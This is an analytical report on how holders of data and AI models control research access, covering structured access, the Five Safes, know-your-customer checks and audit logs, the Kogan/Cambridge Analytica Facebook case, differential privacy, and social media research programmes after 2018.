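# Research Access to AI Models and the Limits of Trusting a Stated Purpose

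## Research access and the ways of controlling it

Research access is an arrangement in which the holder of valuable and risky material lets outsiders study it. The material may be medical records, a social network's user data, or an AI model that its developer does not offer for download. Many holders run a research access programme, which gives approved researchers data or model access that the public does not have. Such programmes are now common in AI. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes with published terms as they stood on 19 September 2026, six of them run by AI companies.

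Holders of data and AI models face much the same problem. A stranger says they are doing research, and the holder has to decide whether to grant access without being able to observe what they intend. Beforehand, the holder has a form and whatever it can find out about the applicant. Afterwards, it has a record of what they did, provided it kept control of the environment where they worked. Granting access too easily can end badly, as it did when a Cambridge psychologist collected Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. Refusing too readily also does harm, though less visibly. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016), a guide to designing access to confidential statistics, points out that public bodies rarely count the loss to society when a valid project does not go ahead.

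### Interfaces and copies

A developer can give researchers an AI model itself, or only let them use it through an interface that the developer controls. Shevlane (2022) named the second arrangement structured access. It requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the model, for example by leaving a dangerous ability out of its training, or applied through procedure, for example when staff turn away an applicant who wants a language model for medical diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building a copy. Without these, use controls do little, because a user who can retrain a model can also train away its refusals.

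Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. Outsiders reached it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send text to the model and receive its answers. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as pulling keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could monitor what people sent, cut off anyone who broke the rules, and change the rules.

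None of these controls work once the user holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. The developer cannot take the copy back, and the recipient can easily pass it on. This matters because people are bad at predicting what a technology will do before it is released. Shevlane notes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that a developer who provides access through an interface can withdraw the model or narrow its scope if it is doing damage.

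Engineers have tried to restrict the use of local copies, for instance by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. Shevlane thought this would be difficult. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes intermediate options. A developer could let only credentialed researchers download a risky model, or could let people work with it in a sandbox without access to the raw weights. A credential check screens the recipient only once, and after the download, preventing misuse depends on that person's conduct and computer security. With a sandbox, the developer can still withdraw access later.

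### What each control can establish

Model holders rely mostly on four controls. Purpose declarations and know-your-customer checks apply mainly before access begins, while audit logs and secure enclaves apply mainly during and after it.

A purpose declaration is the applicant's statement of what they will use the access for. On its own, it is not evidence that they will use it that way. Desai and colleagues describe increasingly strict ways for a holder to handle purpose: impose no restriction, record names and addresses, check the application against a list of legal and ethical requirements, or have expert assessors scrutinise the justification. An expert can often tell whether a project is lawful, coherent and reasonably safe on its own terms. Anthropic, for example, puts applications to its AI for Science programme through a biosecurity assessment. But no expert can tell from the text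 whether the applicant will carry out that project or a different one. The declaration becomes more useful later, when the holder can compare the applicant's conduct with it. For example, when researchers ask to take results away from Genomics England, which keeps a national library of patients' genomes, its staff check whether the request fits the original study proposal.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who the applicant is and whom they work for. The method comes from banking. Under CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean publication of a worldwide anti-money-laundering standard, a bank must confirm a customer's identity from independent documents, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, learn what the account is for, and keep checking that transactions fit what it knows. It must also verify anyone who acts on the customer's behalf and turn the customer away if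 it cannot complete the checks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to AI and separates the merits of a proposed use from the identity and trustworthiness of the user.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) estimates that existing services can verify a user's identity for a one-time cost of under $2, but trustworthiness is harder to check. In *Know Your Scientist*, a proposal for AI tools in biology, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) would have research institutions vouch for their own staff and take responsibility for vetting them. The plan's strength is that an institution has something to lose when it vouches for a researcher. Job titles and publication lists are weaker evidence than they look. Desai and colleagues write of the "myth of the 'good professor'" and report a strong impression among data professionals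 that seniority, if anything, goes with less trustworthy behaviour. Customers may also evade checks, as they did in finance. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Some split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and others hid behind shell companies. At best, a know-your-customer (KYC) check gives the holder a user's real name and someone who will take responsibility for that user.

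An audit log records who did what with the data or model, so that the holder can check later. The US standards institute NIST defines it in its glossary entry *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". The holder can learn from it which account opened which file or sent which request, and when, but not for certain who was using the account or what they wanted. Somebody also has to read the log. Desai and colleagues consider electronic supervision and audit logs much more effective than physical supervision for data centres that researchers access remotely, and they add that staff do not usually watch security cameras regularly. Feldman and colleagues would monitor patterns of behaviour for anything that does not fit the declared purpose. These methods require the work to happen on the holder's own system, because a researcher who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no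 log that the developer can read.

A secure enclave is a controlled computing environment, or a physical room, where researchers work on material they cannot take away. Health researchers call it a trusted research environment, and Genomics England's *How your data is used* describes it as "a reading library – not a lending library". Anything a researcher wants to remove, such as a table for a publication, goes through an output check, also called an airlock. Checkers can apply fixed rules, for instance that every cell of a table must cover at least ten people, or they can start from the rules and then use judgement. Desai and colleagues prefer judgement for research, because a rigid rule blocks harmless results and can also pass harmful ones that satisfy it. With an enclave and a working airlock, the holder knows what left, apart from what a researcher memorised or photographed. These controls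 make work harder for researchers, who find workarounds when the settings are badly designed. Desai and colleagues recall a project whose terms required its members to eventually destroy all copies of a file. Because the server made a backup each night, they had to upload the file and remove it again every working day.

### The Five Safes

Data holders have a common scheme for putting such controls together. By Desai and colleagues' account, it began in 2003 as a description of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a centre for confidential research data at the UK's Office for National Statistics. It got its name ten years later, from an unknown New Zealander's Google search. The Five Safes are five questions, each of which the holder can take up separately:

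- Safe people: can the holder trust these researchers to use the data properly? The health study Our Future Health, in *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, describes reviewing each researcher, their organisation and the country where they are based.
- Safe projects: is this use appropriate? At Our Future Health an independent board reviews every project and approves only research in the public good.
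- Safe settings: does the place of access limit unauthorised use? Genomics England keeps its genome data inside a monitored research environment.
- Safe data: could someone recognise a person in the data? UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework* rules out direct identifiers such as names and dates of birth.
- Safe outputs: could someone recognise a person in the results? Under the University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)*, only summary data may leave, after staff have reviewed it.

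Each of the five "safes" is a scale, and a holder need not score high on all of them. *Using the Five Safes* illustrates the trade-off with three arrangements. When anyone may download a file, the holder anonymises the data fully because there is no other protection. When researchers download a file under licence, the holder can leave in more detail, though still not much, because people are careless and forgetful. In a trusted research environment, the data can be very detailed because the holder tightly controls the people, projects, setting and outputs.

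The scheme has spread widely. Green and Ritchie call it a perceived international standard, and the UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) focuses on it, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. Its treatment of purpose is still debated. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, suggest that the project question should come first, since the other four mostly implement a decision that the use is worthwhile. They had watched Australia consult on a data-sharing law, where most of the concerns were about projects. One recurring question was how to stop people from reusing data for unapproved purposes.

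### Four ways access goes wrong

A control that works against one kind of failure can be useless against another, so it helps to separate the failures too.

An applicant may lie about their purpose, with no intention of doing the research they describe. A KYC check helps if they also give a false name or employer, and a good reviewer may notice a project that makes no sense. Checks before access can find little evidence of the lie if the applicant is a real researcher at a real university with a plausible plan.

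The applicant's purpose may change. They meant what they wrote, and then a better idea, a new employer or a buyer came along. Nobody could have detected this at the door, because there was nothing yet to detect. The holder needs a log to compare with the declaration, or an end date that gives it an occasion to ask again. The published terms of AI programmes are thin on this point. In Lavinda's sample nine programmes out of ten stated who could apply, but six gave no duration and seven reported no measure of use or results. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists was among the exceptions on duration, with a term of a year, or about six months for high-risk work. (Lavinda studied public documents, and companies may do more in private.)

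Someone other than the applicant may gain access by borrowing or stealing a login, or by receiving a forwarded file. Genomics England's *Data security* forbids researchers to share their login details, and the organisation can ban a whole institution if one user deliberately breaches security. Desai and colleagues observe that researchers who cannot do the analysis themselves have an incentive to let in an unauthorised person who can. If that person borrows a researcher's account, the audit log attributes their activity to the researcher.

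Harm can also happen when the stated purpose is honest. A careful researcher might publish a table that reveals someone's identity, or run a safety test that reaches a real system. Desai and colleagues report that, in academic use of data, the great majority of breaches are mistakes. The next largest group comes from researchers who ignored a rule because it was inconvenient, with no wish to identify anyone. They conclude that training researchers to share the data holder's aims does more good than threatening them with the law, especially as they knew of no national statistics office that had ever brought a criminal case against a researcher. However, their evidence covers only known breaches, so a skilful liar would not appear in it. The proportions may also be different for AI models, because a model's abilities are worth more to a criminal than a labour survey is.

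### Where data and models differ

Downloaded data is as hard to recall as downloaded model weights. Progress Educational Trust reported that research groups still have UK Biobank records from before the charity moved to a platform-only system in 2024. Shevlane suggests that developers could avoid giving out copies of a model by running researchers' code on it themselves and returning only the results, much as some health-data services already do.

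The comparison with personal data fails because models can cause a different kind of harm. Data can expose the people in it. A holder has a fairly definite test for that harm, which is whether anyone can recognise a person from the data, and can reduce the risk by removing details. A model can give its user new abilities, and the victims may have no connection with the model. Shevlane argues that personal data is factual, so a holder can release some facts and withhold others, whereas a model is closer to "how to" information, like the blueprint of a weapon, and no part of a blueprint permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for that code online, which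 gave them full use of it.

Safe people, safe projects and safe settings apply to AI models fairly easily, but safe data and safe outputs do not. The closest equivalent to de-identifying data is adding safeguards to the model (refusals, filters and monitoring), but researchers often need the developer to relax these. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted institutions more detailed answers on dual-use biology while still blocking anything associated with weapons. Outside evaluators who test for dangerous abilities may need even deeper access, as well as information about the model and enough time, which are the three headings in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

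Checking outputs is harder still. A clerk can check a table by counting the people behind each cell, but there is no comparable count for a protein design. Feldman and colleagues argue that new threats slip past content filters because nobody can yet reliably predict biological function. Answers that are harmless individually can also pose a risk together, because a user who collects enough of them can train another model on them, which is called distillation.

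A stated purpose therefore matters more with a model than with data in an enclave. Someone who lies to a health-data service and is approved still has to get identifying data out through the airlock. With a less restricted model, the reply itself gives the liar what they wanted, and the same reply might have been the right one to give an honest virologist.

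## Facebook and the Cambridge personality app

Aleksandr Kogan joined the University of Cambridge as a psychologist in 2012 and founded a laboratory there to study kindness and well-being. The following year he began writing papers with researchers at Facebook, who gave him tables of friendships between countries and of emoji use by age and gender. Nobody could identify a person from these tables. Kogan told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that he received the first ones by email, with no signed agreement. To get data about individuals, he built a Facebook app, called the CPW Lab app after his laboratory, through which people who took his surveys could share their profiles.

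A year later Kogan was using the app to collect profiles for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Investigators in the US and the UK reconstructed what happened, but their accounts are not equally strong evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, gave the fullest account in its December 2019 *Complaint* against Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former head. Both men settled. The company was bankrupt and never answered a separate complaint against it, so under its own rules the FTC could treat the allegations as fact, though no hearing had tested them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could examine the company's own computers, which it had seized. It closed its investigation with a letter to Parliament that drew on 700 terabytes of material (ICO, 2020). Kogan gave his own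 account to legislators in both countries, but he had an obvious interest in presenting himself well.

### How one user exposed hundreds of friends

Apps obtained profile data through Facebook's Graph API. A user logged in to an app with their Facebook account, saw a list of the data it requested, and agreed. The app could then collect that user's profile and, under version 1 of the API, their friends' profiles too, although the friends had never used the app and generally knew nothing about it. Kogan told the committee that users could share anything a friend let them see with an app, unless the friend's privacy settings prevented it. That included the friend's birthday, city and liked pages, but not their private messages to other people.

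The FTC had objected to this arrangement in 2011, alleging that users who restricted their profiles to "Friends Only" were still exposing them to whatever apps those friends used. Facebook settled and agreed to obtain users' consent before sharing their data. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019) concluded that the Cambridge Analytica scandal would not have happened if Facebook had fully complied with the settlement. Facebook's vice-president Richard Allan argued to the MPs that the company's privacy controls amounted to consent.

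In April 2014 Facebook announced version 2 of the interface, under which an app could see only its own users. New apps had to comply at once, but existing apps had a year's grace. Kogan's app already existed. According to the FTC, this made him an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate SCL Elections, which Nix also ran. (The two firms shared staff so freely that Kogan said he was unclear about the distinction, and "SCL" will do for both here.)

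SCL wanted to profile American voters. Researchers at Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre had shown that an algorithm could estimate someone's personality from the Facebook pages they had liked, scoring them on five traits, including openness and neuroticism. SCL first tried to buy an existing collection of such data from David Stillwell, a psychologist at the centre. According to *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (Kogan, 2018), Stillwell declined because he had told his users that the data was for academic purposes. SCL therefore needed new data, and Kogan had an app that could still collect it. He set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), at the end of May 2014, and it signed a contract with SCL on 4 June.

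Over that summer the survey firm Qualtrics recruited Americans to answer questions and log in to the app, for a few dollars each. Kogan used their survey answers to find out which likes went with which traits. He could then score their friends, who had answered no questions, from likes alone. He generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score. The final step was to match people by name, date of birth and location to voter records that SCL supplied. SCL received the matched records with the scores attached, at first for eleven states and in 2015 for the rest. In all, SCL received about 30 million profiles, according to *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (Kogan, 2018), written for a US Senate subcommittee.

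The published numbers vary, partly because they count different things:

| Source | People who logged in | People reached |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | 250,000–270,000 in the US | 50–65 million friends, including at least 30 million identifiable people in the US |
| ICO | About 300,000 worldwide | Up to 87 million worldwide, on Facebook's estimate |
| Kogan, to MPs | 200,000–300,000 survey participants | No figure |
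| Kogan, to the US Senate | No figure | About 30 million profiles passed to SCL |

The 30 million are the people whose profiles reached SCL, while 87 million is the upper limit on the number of people whose data the app collected. The FTC's and the ICO's figures both work out to roughly 200 to 300 friends for each person who logged in, which is the average Kogan gave the MPs. These figures may still not be exact, since Facebook gave two different counts even for the app's British users, 1,040 and 1,765.

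Regulators and newspapers usually call the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but Kogan says that this was a later version, a free personality quiz that only a few hundred people used. He says that none of its data went to SCL.

### What Kogan told Facebook, the users and his university

Under the lab app's original terms, its data was for academic purposes. On 6 May 2014 Kogan asked Facebook for extended permissions to keep collecting user data for research after the app's one-year grace period ended. The ICO found that Facebook refused because the request would have breached its terms of service, but let the app keep running for the rest of the grace period. The refusal did not change what the app could collect during that time.

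Before the surveys for SCL began, GSR renamed the app and replaced its terms. Christopher Wylie, who then worked for SCL, provided the new terms. Kogan says he believed Wylie was an expert in data law. The new terms did not mention the university or academic use, and they let GSR "sell, licence (by whatever means and on whatever terms)" the data it gathered. Facebook's login page linked to them, but nobody at Facebook had to approve the change. Kogan told the committee that a developer could alter an app's name, description and terms, and "you just save changes". He estimated that the new terms had been posted for at least a year and a half before anyone at Facebook mentioned them. By his account, he first looked at Facebook's policy for developers in March 2015 and discovered that it was inconsistent with what he had done.

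Survey participants could read two descriptions of the project. A clause in the terms presented the app as part of GSR's research into what Facebook data could predict about people's lives. It did not mention politics, and Kogan conceded to the MPs that it should have. The other description appeared just before the login and read "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The FTC alleges that Kogan and SCL added this after half of the participants had refused to share their data. Despite this promise, the app collected each participant's Facebook user ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile, and the names of their friends. Anyone who followed the link to the terms could have noticed the contradiction, because the terms listed names among the data GSR might collect, but Kogan thought that few people, if any, had read them.

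Cambridge's ethics committees had approved Kogan's academic studies but did not review his work for SCL. He told the MPs that there was no real mechanism for a company to seek such approval. He needed no permission to register GSR at his college address, where he lived. The university did know something about the project. SCL had dropped the Psychometrics Centre from it after the centre asked for $500,000, and the centre's head complained to the university's lawyers. SCL wrote to the lawyers in Kogan's defence in June 2014. Kogan said the dispute was mostly about money. He did not tell the university that the project conflicted with Facebook's rules because, he says, he did not know it did.

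The lab's promise of academic use may well have been true when Kogan made it in 2013. He says that the lab's own data, from 5,000 to 15,000 participants, never went to SCL, and that the app's purpose changed in 2014. The assurance about names, however, was false when participants read it.

The description of the project as research is harder to classify, because research was a real purpose but a misleading one to state on its own. Kogan told the MPs that he had planned political, academic and commercial uses together, and that his payment under the first contract was the right to keep the dataset. "I was rewarded with data," he said. His application of 6 May is hard to classify for the same reason. He made it after months of talks with SCL, but he also wanted data for papers.

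These failures call for different checks. Facebook could have caught the changed purpose by reviewing an app whenever its developer rewrote the terms. It could have caught the false promise by comparing it with the data the app requested, although the promise appeared in the survey, where Facebook may never have seen it. Neither check would catch a half-true purpose. A check on GSR's owners would not have helped much either, because Kogan and a fellow psychologist, Joseph Chancellor, each owned half. Asking who was paying for the participants would have revealed SCL's role.

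### The deletion certificates

Some people at Facebook knew that something was wrong before the public did. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, three senior managers exchanged emails about GSR in 2015, before *The Guardian* reported on 11 December that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using a firm that had harvested Facebook data. After the report, Facebook banned the app and demanded that Kogan and SCL delete everything, which Kogan says included the harmless tables of friendships between countries.

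By then several copies of the data existed. Wylie had left SCL and founded a company called Eunoia, which received the fullest copy, including the raw likes, in exchange for other data that Kogan says it never delivered. Kogan's laboratory had an anonymised copy, and a colleague in Toronto had a set of predictions. Kogan certified in the first half of 2016 that he had deleted his data. He told the MPs that he was less confident about SCL and Eunoia, and that he had no power to enforce anything.

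The ICO compared SCL's promise with its internal records. SCL staff searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. On or around 3 April 2017, Nix signed a certificate for Facebook stating that the data had been "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage". At about the same time, employees were running scripts to remove more of it from linked databases and backups, including a database named "kogan_import". The first search had therefore left a substantial store of the data in place for over a year, and Facebook had no way of noticing. Even after the second round, staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked.

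The ICO later found more data that appeared to come from GSR and SCL on servers and in personal Gmail accounts, though it could not always trace the data to Kogan's app. In December 2019 the FTC alleged that individuals or other entities still had the data, or models based on it.

Kogan told the MPs that Facebook took no measures to confirm the deletion. DataIQ's *ICO confirms maximum £500,000 fine for Facebook* (2018) reports the ICO's conclusion that Facebook had done too little after December 2015 to make sure of it, and had not suspended SCL from the platform until 2018. Kogan nevertheless defended Facebook, arguing that an audit catches only people who are trying to comply and have missed a few files, because anyone else can put the data on a hard drive and hide it under a mattress. An audit could miss a hidden drive, as he said, but an auditor at SCL in 2016 would have had a good chance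 of finding a database with Kogan's name on it. A signed certificate can put someone on record, and it may prompt a last round of deletion, as it perhaps did in April 2017, but it cannot show that no copy remains. UK Biobank had the same problem in 2026, when it could not confirm that its own data had been deleted.

### Was this ordinary conduct?

When the affair became a public scandal in March 2018, Facebook blamed Kogan. The company said that he had lied to it, and its deputy general counsel called his work a "scam" and a "fraud", words that the committee's chair read back to Kogan a month later. Kogan replied that Facebook was managing a crisis. He told the committee that thousands of other developers had mined the platform in the same way, but that his work had become linked to the Trump campaign. In his testimony for the Senate subcommittee, he described blanket consent as standard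 industry practice and quoted Facebook's own terms as an example. He told the senators that he had thought such collection "completely normal", according to Courthouse News' *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role*.

Access to friends' data was a published feature of Facebook's interface, and the FTC had complained about it in 2011. Facebook had also employed Chancellor, Kogan's equal partner in GSR, since November 2015. Kogan even denied that he had broken Facebook's policy, arguing that a document nobody enforces is not really a policy.

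That last step does not work. Collecting friends' data may have been routine, but a false promise about names is still false if other developers collect names too. Nor did everyone in Cambridge accept that data gathered for one purpose could be used for another. Stillwell had refused to sell his for that reason, and Kogan told the MPs that selling the laboratory's data would have been "a very serious breach of ethics". His defence is better evidence about Facebook, because if he is right that thousands of developers behaved the same way, the company's rules did little to restrain them.

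The harm is also less certain than many accounts of the scandal suggest. Kogan estimated that his scores were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. They were more accurate than random guessing but less accurate than assuming that everyone was average. He told the Senate there was "almost no chance" that the data could have helped a campaign. He had an interest in saying so, but the ICO reached a similar view of the methods from SCL's own files. It found mostly standard, freely available software, and it thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to build the models. Some of SCL's staff were sceptical too.

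The ICO suspected that campaigns, possibly including the 2016 presidential campaign, had used some of the data, but it could not determine which data or where. It ruled out use in the Brexit referendum because the records SCL received concerned American voters. No one has shown that the profiles changed a vote. People whose profiles were taken without their knowledge still had a grievance, and the regulators' penalties did not depend on the election result.

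### The penalties and the price of a lie

The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the most the law then allowed. Bird & Bird's *Facebook Cambridge Analytica monetary penalty* quotes the Commissioner as saying that, without the cap, a higher fine would have been "reasonable and proportionate". The fine equalled about five minutes of Facebook's revenue, which was $16.9 billion in the last quarter of that year.

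Facebook appealed, arguing that the ICO had no evidence that anyone had shared British users' data. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, answered that Facebook's offence was letting apps harvest data without informed consent and then failing to keep it safe. A year later the two sides settled. Facebook paid without admitting liability, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*. The ICO (2019) described the matter in its statement as "suspected failings".

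The case settled, so no tribunal ruled on the part of the penalty notice that matters most for research access. *The long arm of data privacy*, a summary by the law firm Edwin Coe, explains that the app's operator had given Facebook a specific undertaking and broken it. The ICO considered this irrelevant to Facebook's liability because Facebook had done little or nothing to check that the app was following its rules. On that view, a data holder cannot defend itself by pointing to the applicant's promise.

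The FTC's fine on Facebook in July 2019 was far larger, at $5 billion, and covered its privacy failings more generally, as the Washington Examiner's *FTC claims Trump consultant Cambridge Analytica misled Facebook users* reported. Those who had obtained the data faced lighter sanctions. Kogan and Nix accepted FTC orders that restricted their future business and required them to delete the data. In Britain, Nix was disqualified as a company director for seven years. SCL paid a fine, £15,000 according to the committee and £18,000 according to the ICO, for ignoring an order about one professor's request to see his own data.

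A calculation shows why a declaration could not restrain anyone under these conditions. Suppose the data is worth V to someone who lies to get it, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is F. The liar expects to gain V − pF, so the threat deters them only if pF is greater than V. As a hypothetical example, if the data is worth $1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $20 million. At a 50% chance, it must exceed $2 million. A $500,000 penalty would not deter the liar even if detection were certain.

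If the holder can take the data back before the liar has profited from it, the liar loses V as well as paying F, and the condition becomes p × (F + V) > V. At a 50% chance of detection, the necessary penalty falls from $2 million to $1 million, but at 5% it falls only from $20 million to $19 million. Recovery adds little when detection is unlikely, and it has to be prompt. SCL had held Kogan's first batch of data for about a year when *The Guardian* published its story.

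The actual value was close to the illustrative figure. Kogan said SCL paid about $800,000 to recruit participants and later £230,000 for the second batch of data. The FTC puts the project's costs at over $500,000. A buyer who believes in the data will pay for it, whether or not the profiles can sway voters. The chance of detection was low because Facebook did not review the new terms and Kogan kept the data on his own servers. The penalty was also limited to what GSR could pay, and the company had about £8,000 left when it closed in 2017.

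The formula assumes that the applicant does the calculation. If Kogan really had not read Facebook's policy until March 2015, a heavier penalty would not have changed what he did the previous summer. He also lost his collaboration with Facebook, which he had expected to help his academic career. No regulator imposed that loss, and a loss of that kind probably matters more to a researcher than to a consultancy.

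Facebook could not do much about the penalty for lying, which depends on courts and on what the offender owns. It had more influence over the chance of detection and over what a liar stood to gain. It could have made detection more likely by reading the terms that developers posted, or by keeping the data on its own systems. Version 2 of the interface reduced the potential gain well before platforms closed off much more of their data after 2018. Under version 1, Kogan's participants cost SCL less than two cents for each friend whose profile they exposed. Under version 2, the same payments would have bought only the participants' own profiles, at about three dollars each.

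## Social media research programmes after 2018

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, Facebook restricted the data outside apps could collect through its Graph API. In 2015, when the grace period for version 1 ended, apps had already lost the access to friends' profiles that Kogan relied on. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the new restrictions ended the last systematic way to collect Facebook data within the company's terms. Political scientists studying how false stories spread lost access along with the makers of quiz apps. Over the next eight years, platforms and then the European Union tried to build research programmes that relied less on an applicant's word.

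### Social Science One

Facebook announced Social Science One, the first of these programmes, in April 2018. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, designed it. A commission of academics would see internal company information under confidentiality agreements, and in exchange its members agreed not to publish from what they saw. Other academics would apply for data. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, organised the peer review of their proposals, and charitable foundations paid for the work. Grantees did not need Facebook's approval to publish. The first twelve teams learned in April 2019 that they had been selected.

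Academics chose the projects, but Facebook still controlled the data. King and Persily had expected the data to take about two months to prepare, but it took twenty. Facebook worried about European data protection law, the FTC, and the chance that someone could identify individuals from a detailed table. The foundations lost patience and gave the company until 30 September 2019 to deliver. In December the project's European advisers complained publicly. The full dataset arrived in February 2020.

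The Facebook dataset covered about 38 million web links that users had shared publicly. For each link, researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked, shared or reacted to it, broken down by month, country, age group and gender, and in the United States by political leaning. Facebook deliberately added small errors to nearly all of these numbers.

### How noise protects a count

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published figures. The holder adds random noise to each figure before releasing it. Take two versions of a dataset, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A method M of producing figures is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

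Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε (epsilon) is small, the results look much the same whether or not that person is in the data.

Suppose 1,000 women in one age group shared a link in March, and the holder sets ε at 0.5. The holder draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is 1/ε, or 2. The draw is +3, so the holder publishes 1,003.

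A snooper already knows that 999 of the women shared the link and wants to know whether Anna did too. If she did, the true count was 1,000 and the noise was +3, which has a likelihood of ¼ × e^(−3/2), or 0.056. If she did not, the true count was 999 and the noise was +4, which has a likelihood of ¼ × e^(−4/2), or 0.034. The first likelihood is e^0.5 (about 1.65) times the second, the largest ratio the definition allows. A snooper who started at 50% should now put the probability that Anna shared the link at about 62%.

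This protection works equally well against dishonest and careless researchers. If a peer reviewer wrongly approves an applicant who lied, that applicant still cannot learn much about Anna.

The noise makes counts less accurate, especially for small groups. Noise with a scale of 2 typically moves a count by two or three, which hardly matters for a count of 1,000 but makes a count of 3 nearly meaningless. The holder also has to limit releases, because a snooper could average ten independently noisy versions of the same count and remove much of the noise. The epsilons add up, so ten releases at 0.5 allow a likelihood ratio of up to e^5, or about 148.

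Facebook's version differed in drawing the noise from a bell curve, which gives a slightly weaker guarantee, and in protecting single actions, such as one person's click on one link. The company added enough noise to protect all the actions of nearly every user. King and other statisticians were able to work out how to correct for the noise because Facebook had published how much it added.

### The missing Americans

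In September 2021 Facebook told researchers about another fault in the dataset, which left out about half of the company's American users, those whose political leaning Facebook could not classify. By then academics had been using the data for a year and a half. Mimizuka and colleagues attribute the gap to production errors.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem because the dataset did not match a separate report Facebook had just published on the most widely viewed posts in the United States. The dataset alone gave little sign of the error, because a table of counts does not show that a group of people was left out. If Americans viewed a link two million times and half of those views came from unclassified users, the dataset would show about one million views, give or take the noise. A researcher could correct for the noise perfectly and still be wrong by a factor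 of two. Researchers could also attribute odd-looking figures to the noise.

The error halved a dataset meant for studying politics and also biased it towards the politically active, because people who engage with political pages are the easiest to classify.

There is no good evidence that Facebook did this deliberately, and the company apologised. But while Facebook could control and record what researchers did with its data, researchers could not examine the raw data or the programs that had turned it into a table. Confidentiality agreements, peer review and differential privacy proofs do not check whether such a table matches the raw data. Someone independent would have had to check that by recounting a sample of the original records.

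### The Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University (NYU), collected data on Facebook's political advertisements without depending on the company's cooperation. Their project, the NYU Ad Observatory, offered a browser extension that copied the political advertisements each volunteer saw on Facebook, along with the company's explanation of why that person had been targeted. About 16,000 people installed it. Facebook's public archive of political advertisements lacked most of this targeting information.

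Facebook's terms forbade automated data collection, and in October 2020 it told the researchers to stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the advertisement archive and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts. The company said that the extension gathered information about people who had not consented, and that it was following the privacy programme the FTC had ordered. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names appear on the advertisements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends.

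Two days later the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, Samuel Levine, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the order had not required it to suspend the accounts.

The Ad Observatory's browser extension, like Kogan's app, let an outsider gather data through volunteers' accounts. Kogan's participants exposed hundreds of friends without their knowledge, while the Ad Observatory's volunteers mostly exposed companies and campaigns that had paid to advertise. Facebook let Kogan's app keep running in 2014 but shut down the Ad Observatory, the more careful project, in 2021.

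### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

In 2016, Facebook had bought CrowdTangle, which gave journalists and researchers a fairly open view of public posts, though only from larger pages and groups. Reporters used it to publish daily lists of the links that drew the most reactions on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated these lists. Facebook managers objected, fairly, that reactions do not show how many people saw a post. The company, by then called Meta, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election.

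Other platforms also restricted researchers' access. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free academic interface in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025), an audit of platforms' access rules, puts the old academic allowance at ten million posts a month. X then charged $5,000 a month for one million posts, so at that rate the old allowance would cost $50,000 a month.

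Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which opened in 2023. Researchers can search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see their view counts, which CrowdTangle lacked. Meta chose a data archive at the University of Michigan to review applications, so that its own staff would not judge the applicants. Universities must still sign an agreement with Meta, and the head of one American laboratory told Mimizuka and colleagues that this took several weeks, maybe a few months.

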